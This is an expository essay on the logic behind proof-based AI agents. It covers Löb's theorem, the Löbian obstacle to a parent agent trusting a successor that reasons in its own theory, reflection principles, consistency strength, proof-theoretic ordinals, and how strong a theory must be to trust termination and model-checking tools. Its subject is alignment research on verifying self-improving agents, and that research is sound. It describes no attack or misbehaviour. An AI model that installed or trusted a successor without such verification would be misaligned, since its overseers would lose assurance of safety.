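# Choosing the logical strength of an AI's internal reasoning framework

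## Agents that act on proofs, and the logic they need

A proof-based agent is a program that takes an action only after finding a formal proof that the action meets the program's goal. AI alignment researchers use such agents mostly as models, because they turn the vague question of whether an AI reasons reliably into an exact one about what follows from which axioms. Every formal proof belongs to a theory, which is a formal language with axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. An agent's base theory is the one whose theorems it may act on, and someone has to choose it. If the base theory has too few axioms, the agent fails to prove that good actions are good and does nothing, but if it has a false axiom, the agent may "prove" that a harmful action is safe.

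Small working systems of this kind exist. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can rewrite its own rules if each rewrite comes with a proof that Lean accepts. Lean is software for writing formal proofs, and its kernel is the small program that checks every step. The proof must show that the rewrite leaves existing results unchanged. This allows a rule that makes a number act as a multiplier, so that the expression (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, but rules out a wrapper that doubles every numeric result, since no such proof exists for it. A language model can propose both the change and the proof without needing to be trusted, because the kernel rejects wrong proofs.

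A gate like this will refuse some good changes whatever theory it uses. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) give a program a score of 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and a score of 0 otherwise. They prove that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept exactly the updates that raise the score. From a program that scores 0, they build a replacement that runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a replacement that still scores 0 or rejects one that scores 1. If a gate accepts only updates it can prove are improvements within a time limit, and every theorem of its theory is true, then its only errors are rejections of good updates. Adding true axioms to the theory lets the gate accept more improvements, but never all of them.

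### A controller and its replacement

Suppose a program in a chemical plant controls a valve that must stay shut. This program, the parent, may install a new controller, its successor, only after proving in its base theory T that the successor never opens the valve.

Suppose first that the successor is a short fixed program that reads a pressure gauge each second and sends "heat", "cool" or "wait" to the rest of the plant. The parent can prove by induction that the successor never sends "open". It has sent no "open" signal at the start, and since no line of its code sends one, if it has sent none by step n, it has sent none by step n + 1. Almost any theory is strong enough for this proof.

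Now suppose the successor is cleverer and writes new control scripts as conditions change. Before running a script c, it looks for a proof in T of the statement Safe(c), which is "script c never sends the open signal", and it runs only scripts for which it finds one. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove:

(1) For every script c, if the successor runs c, then T proves Safe(c).

What it needs before installing the successor is:

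(2) For every script c, if the successor runs c, then Safe(c).

The two lines differ by one step, from "T proves Safe(c)" to "Safe(c)". Whether the parent can take this step depends on what T proves about itself, even though the step seems trivial to a person who already believes T.

The parent can't avoid the step by inspecting all the scripts in advance. If it could foresee every script the successor will write, it would already be as capable as the successor, and there would be little point in building one. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call this the Vingean principle and conclude that a self-improving agent must reason abstractly about its smarter successors. An Alignment Forum page, also titled *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not know which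 moves it would make. They ran it because they understood how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it would choose moves aimed at winning. Formally, the principle means that the parent may mention the successor's actions only under a quantifier, as in "for every script c".

The Vingean principle matters most to the designer of an agent that improves itself, since such an agent makes this kind of decision repeatedly, each time about something more capable than itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the relation as lopsided in both directions, because the parent decides exactly what to build but what it builds is much more intelligent than the parent. Fallenstein and Soares use proof because it seems to them the best available formal model of abstract reasoning, whereas expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational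 agent, fails to respect the principle. They don't expect real agents to act on formal proofs alone.

### Theories, proofs and statements about programs

A theory is formal if its proofs can be checked mechanically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that an algorithm must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. The algorithm can then decide whether a sequence of formulas is a proof. The notation T ⊢ A means that the theory T proves the statement A.

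Formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so numbers can encode them, and checking a proof becomes a calculation on numbers. A theory with a modest amount of arithmetic can therefore express the relation "p encodes a proof in T of the formula with code a". Putting "there is a p such that" in front gives the provability predicate. Logicians write □A for "there is a proof of A in T". This encoding is how line (1), which is about T, can be a theorem of T.

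Statements about programs fall into classes according to their quantifiers. *Back to Basics* (Smith, 2009) starts with formulas whose quantifiers all have bounds ("for every y up to n"), which a computer can check in a finite number of steps. It then defines the classes by adding unbounded quantifiers in front of these formulas.

| Class | Form | About a program | In the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
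| Π01 | every number n passes a mechanical check | it never crashes | script c never sends the open signal |
| Σ01 | some number n passes a mechanical check | it halts | script c sends the open signal at some point |
| Π02 | for every x there is an n such that the pair passes a mechanical check | it halts on every input | the controller eventually answers every alarm |

A true Σ01 statement can always be confirmed by running the program for long enough. Smith proves a formal version of this, showing that even Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory with no induction, proves every true Σ01 statement. A Π01 statement such as "the program never crashes" is refuted by a single crash, but no finite number of runs without a crash can establish it. Many natural claims mix the two classes. In the scoring of Moser and colleagues, "q is better than p" combines a Σ01 claim (q halts and outputs 1) with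 a Π01 claim (p never does).

### Consistency, soundness and reflection

A theory T is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Anything follows from a contradiction, so T is consistent as long as it does not prove 0 = 1. Con(T) is the Π⁰₁ statement that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, written ¬□(0 = 1).

Soundness asks for more, namely that everything T proves is true, either without restriction or within a stated class such as the Σ01 statements. T cannot express its own unrestricted soundness in a single sentence, because (by a theorem of Alfred Tarski) no formula in T's language picks out exactly the true sentences of that language. Logicians use a scheme instead, an infinite family of axioms of one shape, and call it a reflection principle. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) sets out the two standard versions:

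- Local reflection has one axiom for each sentence A: □A → A.
- Uniform reflection has one axiom for each formula A(x): for every number x, if T proves A(x), then A(x).

Local reflection gives the parent a separate axiom for each script, while uniform reflection covers every script with one axiom. The instance of uniform reflection for the formula Safe(c) justifies the step from line (1) to line (2).

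The valve example needs only a weaker assumption, Con(T), which says that T is consistent. Suppose T proved Safe(c) but the script sent the signal at step n. Those n steps can be carried out within T, so T would also prove that Safe(c) is false and would be inconsistent. Con(T) rules this out. More generally, consistency is equivalent to reflection, local or uniform, for purely universal statements, as *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* also notes. A parent that could prove Con(T) could therefore install the successor.

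### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory containing enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. Löb's theorem generalizes this by identifying which instances of local reflection a theory T can prove about itself. T proves □A → A exactly when T proves A.

The theorem grew out of Leon Henkin's 1952 question of whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Martin Löb proved in a 1955 paper that it is, and he credited the general theorem to the paper's anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

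The proof needs three facts about the provability predicate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists as the Löb conditions:

- (L1) If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- (L2) T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (L3) T ⊢ □A → □□A.

It also needs the diagonal lemma: for any formula C(x), there is a sentence B that T proves equivalent to C applied to B's own code number. Smith constructs B by applying the formula "the result of applying formula x to its own code number has property C" to its own code number. A program that prints its own source code uses much the same trick.

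Assume that T ⊢ □A → A. The proof, following the encyclopedia's, then runs:

1. By the diagonal lemma, choose a sentence B with T ⊢ B ↔ (□B → A).
2. By L1, T proves that the left-to-right half of step 1 is provable: T ⊢ □(B → (□B → A)).
3. Two uses of L2 distribute the box: T ⊢ □B → (□□B → □A).
4. By L3, T ⊢ □B → □□B.
5. Steps 3 and 4 give T ⊢ □B → □A.
6. Step 5 and the assumption give T ⊢ □B → A.
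7. The right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1 is now a theorem, so T ⊢ B.
8. By L1, T ⊢ □B.
9. Steps 6 and 8 give T ⊢ A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem by taking A to be 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

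So the step from "T proves Safe(c)" to "Safe(c)" doesn't help the parent in the plant. For a script that T already proves safe, the step is available but adds nothing. For any other script, it is necessarily unavailable. If script c opened the valve and T proved "if T proves Safe(c), then Safe(c)", then by Löb's theorem T would also prove Safe(c), and the successor could run the script. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, makes the same point about a famous conjecture that might be false.

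Limits on computing power do not remove the problem, even though no real successor searches through infinitely many proofs. For one script and one fixed limit on proof length, T proves that any proof within the limit has a true conclusion by checking the finitely many candidates one at a time, but this amounts to doing the successor's search in advance. Critch proves that a version of Löb's theorem still holds when the limit depends on a variable k. If T proves, for all k, that a proof of p(k) within f(k) characters implies p(k), where f is computable and grows fast enough, then T proves p(k) for every k beyond some point.

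Replacing "provable" with "known" or "believed" doesn't help either, because the proof uses only the three conditions on □ and the self-referring sentence B. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they admit sentences like B. These logics take as an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, or that its beliefs are consistent, and a contradiction then follows by Löb's theorem.

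Rewording Con(T) also appears to let T prove its own consistency. J. Barkley Rosser defined a modified provability predicate that counts a proof only if no proof with a smaller code number establishes the negation. It picks out the same theorems as the ordinary predicate when T is consistent, and T can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. This gives little safety assurance, because T has an early proof that 0 ≠ 1. A later proof of 0 = 1 wouldn't count, so the "consistency" statement would hold even though T was inconsistent.

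Löb's theorem can also lead an agent with no successor to choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if it takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If P is provable, the program finds the proof and takes the $5. P is then true, because the program gets $5 and a conditional whose condition is false counts as true. The program's theory can prove this implication, □P → P, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. Given enough search time, the program therefore takes the $5. It has proved nothing false, and a stronger base theory would not change the result, because Löb's theorem holds there too.

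### A proof in hand and proofs unseen

An agent can still accept a proof that someone shows it. *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (2014) explains that Peano arithmetic can always prove "this particular object u is a proof of P, therefore P", but often cannot prove "some proof of P exists, therefore P". If u is a proof of P, then the theory proves P outright. If it is not, the theory can check that by calculation, and the conditional holds because its first half is false. The second statement is harder to prove because "some proof" includes proofs that nobody has produced.

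In the plant, the parent could keep the successor as an adviser. The successor would send each script with a proof that it is safe, and the parent would check the proof and run the script itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) considers this arrangement, in which the second agent may think but not act, and contrasts it with real delegation, where the first agent has to affirm in advance every judgement the second might make. The adviser arrangement avoids that requirement, but the parent has to check and carry out every action, so a slow parent holds back a fast successor.

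Amin's interpreter has the same advantage as long as each change comes with its own proof. But its gates can also be changed, each through the gate one level up. A parent that approves a new gate is also approving that gate's decisions about proofs the parent has not checked. Amin lists the proof theory of this repeated reflection as an open question.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) gives a definition of trust that fits delegation, under which theory T₁ trusts theory T₂ about a statement A when T₁ proves "if T₂ proves A, then A". Löb's theorem then implies that a theory trusts itself about A only when it already proves A. Writers on self-improving AI call this the Löbian obstacle. Its best-known consequence is that a parent AI reasoning in this direct way can trust only successors with weaker theories than its own. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts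 the obstacle and settles for approximate trust in a successor over a bounded horizon.

### Four theories a designer might choose

Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) has axioms for every function that a program can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before they start, and it allows induction only for formulas without quantifiers. Logicians often treat it as the uncontroversial background for studying other theories. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) notes that many take it to capture David Hilbert's finitist mathematics, the part of mathematics that does not use completed infinite collections.

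Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers. It allows induction for every formula in the language of arithmetic, however many quantifiers the formula has.

Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, with an axiom that every formula defines such a set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is more than enough for all of ordinary analysis and algebra.

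ZFC, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, describes sets of any kind, including sets of sets of numbers and much larger ones. It is more than enough for all ordinary mathematics.

All four contain enough arithmetic for Löb's proof to go through, so choosing a stronger theory doesn't avoid it. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes, ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms, which includes the axioms used in any single proof that a successor could find. But ZFC proves these facts one finite set at a time. If it is consistent, it cannot prove the single statement "every finite set of ZFC's axioms is consistent", which is equivalent to Con(ZFC). Moving from PRA towards ZFC lets the parent prove more scripts safe and vouch for successors that use a theory lower on the list, but it still can't vouch for a successor that reasons in the parent's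 own theory.

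## How theories are ranked, and what each level can prove

PRA, PA, second-order arithmetic and ZFC are listed here from weakest to strongest. Logicians measure strength in several ways, which usually but not always give the same order. The most obvious way is to compare theorems and call a theory T stronger than a theory S if T proves everything S proves and more. This works only for theories that share a language and don't contradict each other. A standard example uses the continuum hypothesis, a claim about how many real numbers there are. ZFC with the hypothesis and ZFC with its negation contradict each other, so comparing theorems ranks neither above the other.

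### Measures of strength

Theories can be compared by interpretability. A theory T interprets a theory S if S's language can be translated into T's so that T proves the translation of every axiom of S. For example, ZFC interprets PA by treating certain finite sets as the natural numbers. A contradiction in S would translate into a contradiction in T, so if T is consistent, S is too.

Consistency strength compares theories only by whether the consistency of one implies the consistency of the other. *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* (Hamkins, 2022) places S at or below T if a fixed background theory proves Con(T) → Con(S). If the background theory also proves the converse, S and T are equiconsistent. If it doesn't, S is strictly below T. The usual way to show that S is strictly below T is to prove Con(S) in T, and *The Gödel Hierarchy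 and Reverse Mathematics* (Simpson, 2009) uses this as the definition. Simpson's definition is closer to what an agent needs, because a parent agent that reasons in T can use Con(S) only if T proves it.

The background theory should be weak. ZFC proves that PA, PA + Con(PA) and every later theory in that series are consistent, so with ZFC in the background they would all look equally strong. Hamkins notes that PRA is enough for nearly all the comparisons logicians care about.

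A designer may care more directly about which Π01 statements a theory proves, such as "script c never sends the open signal". If T proves Con(S), then T also proves every Π01 theorem of S, by the same reasoning that let a parent with Con(T) install its successor. Moving up in consistency strength therefore never loses a safety proof of this kind. David Hilbert hoped to apply the same fact with a weak theory as T and a strong one as S. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (Freund, 2020) explains that if PRA could prove a strong theory consistent, then PRA alone would prove all of that theory's Π01 theorems, and people could use the strong theory for convenience without having to believe it. Gödel's second theorem ended this hope, because a strong theory cannot prove its own consistency and PRA proves even less.

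A theory's provably total functions measure its ability to prove that programs halt. A computable function is provably total in a theory T if T proves, for at least one program that computes it, that the program halts on every input. The claim that a program halts on every input is a Π⁰₂ statement. The provably total functions of PRA are exactly the primitive recursive functions, which are the ones its axioms describe. The Ackermann function, defined below, is computable and total but grows faster than every primitive recursive function, so PRA cannot prove that any program for it halts on every input, while PA can prove this for at least one.

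### Proof-theoretic ordinals

To prove that a program halts, one usually finds a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. For a countdown, a natural number is enough. A nested loop may need a pair of natural numbers (x, y), where at each step either x falls, or x stays the same and y falls. Each time x falls, y can take any value, so no number fixed at the start bounds the remaining steps. The program still halts because the pairs are well-ordered, meaning that no sequence of them descends forever.

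Ordinals measure the length of well-orderings. They start with the natural numbers, followed by ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on to ω·2. The ordinal ω², which comes later, is the length of the ordering of pairs. The towers ω^ω, ω^ω^ω and so on are larger still, and ε0 is the first ordinal above all of them.

The proof-theoretic ordinal of a theory measures how far along the ordinals its proofs of well-ordering reach. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, gives the most common definition as the least upper bound of the lengths of the primitive recursive orderings that the theory proves to be well-ordered. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that the ordinal of Peano arithmetic (PA) is ε0. PA can prove induction along any ordinal below ε0, but not along ε0 itself, and adding induction along ε0 to finitary reasoning is enough to prove that PA is consistent.

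The measure has a weakness because theories represent orderings by programs that compute them, and those programs can encode other information. Suppose a program orders the natural numbers in the usual way unless it finds a contradiction in ZFC, after which it makes the ordering descend forever. If ZFC is consistent, the ordering has length ω, the shortest infinite length, but proving that it is well-ordered amounts to proving that ZFC is consistent. Walsh reports Georg Kreisel's result that, for any reasonable theory, some such presentation of ω yields that theory's consistency. Logicians avoid these orderings by using "natural" ones, but they have no agreed definition of "natural".

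The common definition of a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal is also coarse, because adding a true arithmetical axiom, such as a consistency statement, leaves the ordinal unchanged. Lev Beklemishev's finer definition counts how many times one must add a consistency statement to a weak arithmetic, continuing through the infinite ordinals, to recover the theory's Π⁰₁ theorems. It still assigns ε₀ to PA, but assigns ε₀·2 to PA + Con(PA).

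### From elementary arithmetic to large cardinals

The table below follows Simpson's list of benchmark theories, with PA and inaccessible cardinals added. RCA0, WKL0, ACA0, ATR0 and Π11-CA0 are parts of second-order arithmetic and differ mainly in which sets of natural numbers they assume to exist.

| Theory | Main assumption | Proof-theoretic ordinal | Something it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFA, elementary function arithmetic | 2^n exists for every n; induction for formulas with bounded quantifiers | ω³ | basic facts about divisibility and primes |
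| PRA | every primitive recursive function is total | ω^ω | 2^2^…^2 exists for a tower of any height |
| RCA0 | computable sets exist; induction for Σ01 formulas | ω^ω | the intermediate value theorem |
| WKL0 | RCA0, and every infinite tree of 0–1 sequences has an infinite path | ω^ω | a continuous function on [0, 1] is bounded |
| PA | induction for every arithmetical formula | ε0 | the Ackermann function is total |
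| ACA0 | every set with an arithmetical definition exists | ε0 | a bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence |
| ATR0 | arithmetical definitions can be repeated along any well-ordering | Γ0 | any two countable well-orderings can be compared in length |
| Π11-CA0 | sets defined with one quantifier over all sets exist | ψ0(Ωω) | every countable abelian group splits into a divisible and a reduced part |
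| Second-order arithmetic | every set definable in its language exists | not known | nearly all ordinary theorems about countable structures and real numbers |
| ZFC | sets of every kind | not known | Con(second-order arithmetic) |
| ZFC + an inaccessible cardinal | a set too large for ZFC to prove it exists | not known | Con(ZFC) |
| ZFC + a measurable cardinal | a much larger set | not known | Con(ZFC + an inaccessible cardinal) |
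| ZFC + a supercompact cardinal | a larger set still | not known | Con(ZFC + a measurable cardinal) |

Γ0 and ψ0(Ωω) are countable ordinals far larger than ε0. Nobody has yet worked out the ordinal of full second-order arithmetic. PRA, RCA0 and WKL0 have the same consistency strength, as do PA and ACA0, because the richer theories in each group prove no new statements of certain kinds. Lean's logic is a little stronger than ZFC, at the level of ZFC extended with inaccessible cardinals.

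The rows above ZFC add axioms stating that "large cardinals" exist. These are sets so big that the sets below them satisfy all of ZFC's axioms. Hamkins's example is a Mahlo cardinal, which lies between the inaccessible and the measurable cardinals. The sets below a Mahlo cardinal form a model of ZFC with arbitrarily large inaccessible cardinals. A theory with a model is consistent, so ZFC + a Mahlo cardinal proves that ZFC + arbitrarily large inaccessible cardinals is consistent.

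### Where the measures part

A theory can have the same consistency strength as ZFC and still be a bad base theory. One example is ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), which adds to ZFC an axiom saying that ZFC is inconsistent. If this larger theory were inconsistent, ZFC would prove Con(ZFC), and by Gödel's second theorem ZFC would then be inconsistent too. Conversely, any contradiction in ZFC is also a contradiction in the larger theory. PRA can carry out both arguments, so the two theories are equiconsistent. Hamkins notes the same fact for PA and PA + ¬Con(PA).

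If ZFC is consistent, however, the larger theory proves a falsehood that matters to an agent. Suppose a script in the chemical plant responds to an alarm by searching for a contradiction in ZFC, and sounds the siren when it finds one. The larger theory proves that the siren will eventually sound, but it never will, so an agent using this theory would approve a script that never answers an alarm. The agent would still be right whenever it proved that a script never opens the valve, because that is a Π⁰₁ statement and the theory's consistency guarantees that its Π⁰₁ theorems are true.

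Interpretability can distinguish theories that have the same consistency strength. For example, Gödel–Bernays set theory extends ZFC with classes, which can be too large to be sets. Hamkins notes that the two theories are equiconsistent but not mutually interpretable.

Freund's example raises consistency strength without adding any provably total functions. It concerns finite binary trees, in which every node has either no children or both a left and a right child. The one-node tree embeds in every tree. A larger tree s embeds in t if it embeds in one of t's two subtrees, or if the left and right subtrees of s embed in the left and right subtrees of t. For each property of trees that a program can enumerate, Freund adds to PA the axiom that there is a finite list of trees with the property such that every tree with the property has one from the list embedded in it. All these axioms are true,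 by a theorem of Joseph Kruskal. Together with PA, they prove Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on for any finite number of steps, and they have exactly the same Π01 consequences as these consistency statements.

The axioms give PA no new provably total functions because of their form. Each is a Σ02 statement: there is an x such that every y passes a mechanical check. The argument runs:

1. A proof uses only finitely many of the axioms. Since each is true, some particular value of x works for it, and "every y passes the check for this x" is a true Π01 statement that implies the axiom. Let ψ be the conjunction of these Π01 statements.
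2. If the axioms help PA to prove that a program p halts on every input, then PA + ψ proves it too.
3. Let p′ be a program that runs p and, at the same time, searches for a counterexample to ψ. It stops when either of these finishes.
4. PA proves that p′ always halts: if ψ is true then p halts, and if ψ is false then the search finds a counterexample.
5. Since ψ is in fact true, the search never finds anything, and p′ computes the same function as p.

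So PA could already prove the function total, using p′ rather than p. The difference matters for verification because an agent usually has to approve a particular program, even if other programs compute the same function. For example, a program might halt on input n unless n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and loop if it does. PA + Con(PA) proves that this program always halts, and PA does not. The function it computes is trivial, so counting provably total functions would not reveal this gain.

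The Paris–Harrington principle, a statement about colourings of finite sets, adds computational strength to PA. It is a true Π02 statement that PA cannot prove, because the numbers it requires grow faster than any function PA can prove total.

### Working backwards from theorems to axioms

A designer often starts with a theorem the agent's work depends on and wants to know how strong a base theory must be to prove it. Reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman began in the mid-1970s, answers this question by proving axioms from theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) illustrates the idea with Euclid's parallel postulate. Given the other axioms of geometry, the postulate and the Pythagorean theorem each imply the other, so proving the theorem requires axioms strong enough to prove the postulate.

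The background theory is normally RCA0, which can prove that every primitive recursive algorithm terminates but cannot prove that any non-computable set exists. In a typical result, Friedman proved that the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, the statement about bounded sequences in the ACA0 row of the table, is equivalent over RCA0 to the main axiom of ACA0. The result is informative because RCA0 is too weak to prove either statement, whereas any theory that proves both trivially proves them equivalent. Simpson reports that several hundred theorems from different areas of mathematics fall into five equivalence classes, one for each of the five main systems.

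People who adopt a weak theory can use these results to see exactly which theorems they give up. Eastaugh (2018), in *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis*, imagines a mathematician who accepts only sets that can be defined without quantifying over all sets, and therefore works in ACA0. A colleague points out that the table's theorem about countable abelian groups implies the main axiom of Π11-CA0. The first mathematician must then either go without an ordinary theorem of algebra or accept a stronger theory. An AI designer who settles on ACA0 faces the same choice, though few controllers will need that theorem.

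### What verification work needs

Goodstein sequences show how a theory can prove every individual case of a general claim without proving the claim itself. A sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with the exponents also in base 2, so 4 becomes 2^2. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3^3 − 1 = 26. The next step writes 26 in base 3, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1 again, and so on. The sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109. It reaches 0, but only after more than 10^100,000,000 steps.

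Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Replacing the base with ω at each stage turns each term into an ordinal, so 4, which is 2², becomes ω^ω, and the next term, 26, which is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2. Changing the base doesn't change this ordinal and subtracting 1 lowers it, so an endless sequence would give an endless descent below ε0, which is impossible. For any particular starting number, "the sequence reaches 0" is a true Σ⁰₁ statement, so PA proves it, as even Robinson arithmetic proves all such statements. But Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove the general claim. A parent reasoning in PA could therefore approve a controller that runs Goodstein sequences for any one input, but not for all inputs.

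Few controllers compute Goodstein sequences. Tools that prove termination are more common, and an agent that relies on such a tool wholesale needs to know that every program the tool passes really halts. Size-change termination is one such method. The Ackermann function shows how it works:

- A(0, y) = y + 1
- A(x, 0) = A(x − 1, 1) for x > 0
- A(x, y) = A(x − 1, A(x, y − 1)) for x, y > 0

Two of the three recursive calls reduce the first argument to x − 1. The third, the inner call A(x, y − 1), keeps the first argument the same and reduces the second. In an infinite chain of calls, either x would decrease infinitely often or y would decrease at every call from some point on. Both are impossible, because x never increases and a natural number can't decrease forever.

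A tool cannot inspect infinite chains, so it applies a finite test. It records which arguments fall or stay level in each call and combines the records in every possible way, which produces only finitely many summaries. The program passes if every summary that is unchanged when combined with itself shows some argument falling to a smaller value of the same argument. Frittation, Steila and Yokoyama (2016), in *The strength of the SCT criterion*, studied the theorem that this test gives the same answer as the condition on infinite chains. They proved it equivalent over RCA0 to induction for Σ02 formulas. The original proof had used Ramsey's theorem for pairs, which is stronger than necessary. (It says that if one colours all pairs of natural numbers with finitely many colours, some infinite set has all its pairs in one colour.)

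Proving that the finite test is sound, meaning that every program that passes it halts on every input, requires a theory stronger than RCA0. RCA0 proves that the Ackermann program passes the test, so if it also proved the test sound, it would prove that the Ackermann function is total, which it cannot do. *The strength of SCT soundness* (Frittaion, Pelupessy and colleagues, 2017) proves that soundness is equivalent over RCA0 to the statement that ω^ω^ω is well-ordered. An agent whose base theory is RCA0 could run the test correctly but would not be justified in acting on the result.

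Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko's method for proving that a program terminates can use different quantities for different stretches of a run. Steila and Yokoyama (2015), in *Reverse mathematical bounds for the Termination Theorem*, give the example of a loop that runs while x and y are both positive. If x > y, the loop replaces (x, y) with (y, 2^(x+y)), and otherwise it lowers y by 1. The first kind of step can make y enormous, but it always lowers x, and x never rises. So between any two moments in a run, either x has fallen, or x is unchanged and y has fallen. The method relies on a theorem that a program terminates if finitely many well-founded relations (relations with no infinite descent) together cover every such pair of moments.

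Steila and Yokoyama proved that the Termination Theorem for k relations is equivalent over RCA0 to a weak form of Ramsey's theorem, which says that if all pairs of natural numbers are coloured with k colours, there is an infinite sequence in which every pair of neighbours has the same colour. RCA0 cannot prove this for two or more colours, but for any fixed k, adding it to RCA0 yields no new provably total functions beyond the primitive recursive ones. *Reverse mathematical bounds for the Termination Theorem* shows that if each step of the program and the bound on each relation are primitive recursive, so is the bound on the whole run. According to *Proving termination with transition invariants of height omega* (2014), the method covers exactly the primitive recursive functions when a natural number can measure the descent in each relation. In this form it cannot handle the Ackermann function,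 which size-change termination handles easily.

Controllers are often meant to run forever, so checking them means checking infinite runs. A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence, such as a log of everything a controller ever does, and accepts it if the machine can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. To check that a system meets a specification, a tool can build an automaton for the forbidden behaviour and test whether the system ever produces it. If the tool starts with an automaton for the allowed behaviour, it must complement it, which means building an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences the original rejects. Complementation is also the main step in the proof of Büchi's theorem, which shows that an algorithm can decide every statement about the order of the natural numbers in a language with quantifiers over numbers and sets of numbers.

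*The logical strength of Büchi's decidability theorem* (Kołodziejczyk, Michalewski and colleagues, 2016) proves that complementation is equivalent over RCA0 to induction for Σ02 formulas. For each fixed n of at least 5, the decidability theorem restricted to statements with quantifiers nested to depth n is also equivalent to this induction over RCA0. The depth is fixed because a single statement covering all depths would need a definition of truth that the language lacks.

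Rabin's theorem is the counterpart for infinite binary trees, which can represent all the ways a run might branch. *How unprovable is Rabin's decidability theorem?* (2015) places it far higher. Assuming Π12 comprehension, which is already stronger than Π11-CA0, the theorem is equivalent to determinacy, the claim that one of the two players has a winning strategy in every infinite game of a certain class.

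| Statement | Equivalent to | Background theory | First row of the earlier table that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finite size-change test matches the condition on infinite chains | induction for Σ02 formulas | RCA0 | ACA0 |
| Every program that passes the size-change test halts | ω^ω^ω is well-ordered | RCA0 | ACA0 |
| Podelski–Rybalchenko theorem for k ≥ 2 relations | weak Ramsey's theorem for pairs in k colours | RCA0 | ACA0 |
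| Büchi complementation; Büchi's theorem at each depth n ≥ 5 | induction for Σ02 formulas | RCA0 | ACA0 |
| Rabin's theorem | determinacy for boolean combinations of F_σ sets (countable unions of closed sets) | Π12 comprehension | second-order arithmetic |

PA is missing from the last column only because it has no variables for infinite sequences or sets. ACA0 adds these at the same consistency strength. A designer who wants an agent to trust standard termination and model-checking tools therefore has good reason to use ACA0, but these examples give little reason to use a stronger theory unless the tools work on infinite trees.

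The equivalences apply to an agent that accepts a tool's verdicts in general. If the tool supplies a termination proof for each program, the agent can check that proof, and a weaker theory may be enough. For example, induction along ω² proves that the two-variable loop above terminates, without any form of Ramsey's theorem.

Friedman has conjectured that EFA, a very weak theory, can prove every theorem published in the *Annals of Mathematics* whose statement concerns only finite objects. Goodstein's theorem and the Paris–Harrington principle are not counterexamples, since they came from logic and not from the *Annals*, but they show that the conjecture is about what mathematicians tend to prove and not about all finite truths. The conjecture also offers less reassurance to an agent that reasons about proofs because, as Walsh notes, EFA cannot prove the cut-elimination theorem, which says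 that one can rewrite any proof in pure logic without detours through lemmas. The rewritten proof can be longer by a tower of exponentials, and EFA, unlike PRA, cannot prove that numbers so large always exist.

### One dial or many

The theories in the table can be ranked by consistency strength, though they come from different parts of mathematics and some rest on different ideas of what a set is. Walsh describes a well-known empirical pattern in which natural theories, meaning those that arise in practice, form a single line in consistency strength, apart from ties, with no infinite descent. Even extensions of ZFC that contradict each other turn out to be comparable. No one has proved that this must happen, because no one has a precise definition of a natural theory.

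Theories in general are not linearly ordered by consistency strength. Hamkins uses a sentence η which states that for any proof of η in PA + Con(PA), there is a proof of ¬η with a smaller code number. PA + η and PA + ¬η then have incomparable consistency strengths. Between any two theories of different strength that extend PA, there are two more that are incomparable with each other. Hamkins and Stonestrom (2026), in *The pattern of consistency strength for membership in a computably enumerable set*, show that for every computable pattern of comparisons, there is a program for which the statements "the program outputs n" have consistency strengths in that pattern. They also note that for some program, the statements "it halts on input n" are all incomparable with each other. The programs in these proofs are contrived, but the statements have the same form as ordinary questions in verification.

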